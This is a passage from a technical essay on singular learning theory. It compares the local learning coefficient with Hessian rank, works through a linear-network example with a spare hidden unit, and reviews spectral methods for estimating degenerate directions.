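The proof uses a change of coordinates that splits the loss into a sum of r squares, where r is the Hessian rank, and a remainder that is never negative and has no quadratic part. The squares alone give a coefficient of r/2. Adding the remainder never lowers the loss, so it cannot increase the low-loss volume, and the coefficient is therefore at least r/2. Any excess over r/2 comes from the higher-order terms.

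One of their examples is a linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, whose target needs only one hidden unit. The other unit has to contribute nothing, and there are several ways to arrange this. Counting the directions that change the output gives the ranks in this table:

| Weights of the spare unit | Hessian rank | Twice the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights zero, outgoing weights not | 14 | 14 |
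| Outgoing weights zero, incoming weights not | 21 | 21 |
| Both zero | 12 | 14 |

The working unit accounts for 12 in each case. Silencing the spare unit requires holding either two combinations of its incoming weights or nine combinations of its outgoing weights at zero, because the working unit can cancel the effect of the rest. When all the spare unit's weights are zero, either option works, and the coefficient includes the smaller number, which gives 12 + 2 = 14. The Hessian at that point includes neither, so its rank is 12. The two sets of solutions meet there in a larger version of the cross formed by w₁²w₂².

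All three networks compute the same function using only the working unit. Yet twice the coefficient is 14 or 21, not 12, because it includes the constraints that keep the spare unit from contributing. The Hessian rank also includes such constraints in the first two rows, so neither number counts only what the network uses. Some of the directions in that rank are stiff because changing a zero weight would switch the spare unit on, even though that weight contributes nothing now. They resemble the spurious stiff terms that Guidetti and colleagues found in fitted formulas.

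Muta and Imaizumi suggest that the bound could help decide which small eigenvalues to treat as zero. In networks with smooth hidden units, the estimated coefficient roughly bounded the number of large eigenvalues, although the eigenvalues decayed gradually, with no clear cutoff. The results for ReLU networks did not clearly support the bound, perhaps because the theorem does not cover ReLUs, which have a kink. Even where the bound holds, it limits only how many eigenvalues can be nonzero and doesn't show that we can safely ignore the other directions. A direction along which the loss grows as w⁴, for example, has a zero eigenvalue at the minimum, but moving along it still changes the loss.

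### Cheaper spectral estimates

Estimating the coefficient by sampling is slow. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on a GPU to do it throughout the training of their two-layer language model. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) proposes getting similar information from the eigenvalues of the activation Gram matrix A and the gradient Gram matrix B.

One method examines how curvature disappears as the parameters approach a degenerate point, instead of only its value there. A direction is called dead if the Fisher matrix's curvature along it falls to zero during this approach. If the loss at distance t grows as t²ᵖ, the curvature is proportional to t²ᵖ⁻². It stays constant along an ordinary quadratic direction (p = 1), but along a quartic direction (p = 2), halving the distance divides it by four. The rate of decrease therefore determines p, and in simple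 cases the direction contributes 1/(2p) to the local learning coefficient.

We can partly repair premise 5 by computing the Hessian at several points near the minimum. At the minimum of w⁴, the Hessian is zero, as it would be along a free direction, so we can't distinguish the two there. At nearby points the curvature is 12w², from which we can recover the quartic.

The smallest positive eigenvalue of B shows whether a layer contains a dead direction. In one test network, it shrank about 246-fold at the layer with the dead direction but hardly changed at a comparison layer. To count the dead directions, Shirodkar and Narayanan take the logarithm of the product of B's positive eigenvalues. If r of the eigenvalues shrink at the same rate, the logarithm falls r times as fast as it would if only one shrank. In networks built to have two, three and four dead directions, it fell 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0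 times as fast as in networks with one.

The other tests are harder to interpret. Across 14 linear problems with known coefficients, the spectral measures put the problems in nearly the right order. But multiplying the number of hidden units by the rank of the target did at least as well, and the result is presented only as a basic check. In transformers trained on modular addition, the spectral measures varied with the width of the network, while the sampling estimates did not vary consistently. The true coefficients of these transformers are unknown, so this doesn't show which method was more accurate. The predicted rates also did not hold there, although the measures still changed in the expected direction.

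The activation measure needs only one forward pass and a singular value decomposition, whereas the calibrated sampling estimate used 4,400 forward and backward passes. Shirodkar and Narayanan also point out that their method identifies directions within a layer, which a single coefficient cannot do. However, A and B are averages over data, so they can still hide rare mechanisms and features in superposition.

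### A number, not a set of directions

The local learning coefficient distinguishes between quartic, crossing and free directions, which the Hessian treats alike. But it does not measure how much u contributes to the network f(x) = (u + v)x. The coefficient is ½ at every point on the line u + v = 1, including (1, 0), where u produces the whole output, and (0, 1), where u contributes nothing. Any measure that depends only on the shape of the loss around a point will give the same answer along this line, because the loss has the same shape at each point.

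We also can't tell from a coefficient which directions produced it. A value of 1 could come from two quadratic directions or four quartic ones, and we would not know which weights were involved. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring coefficients for individual attention heads, but the architecture supplied that division of the weights. If a mechanism is spread over several heads, or one head contains several mechanisms, someone has to identify the right weights before measuring their coefficient.
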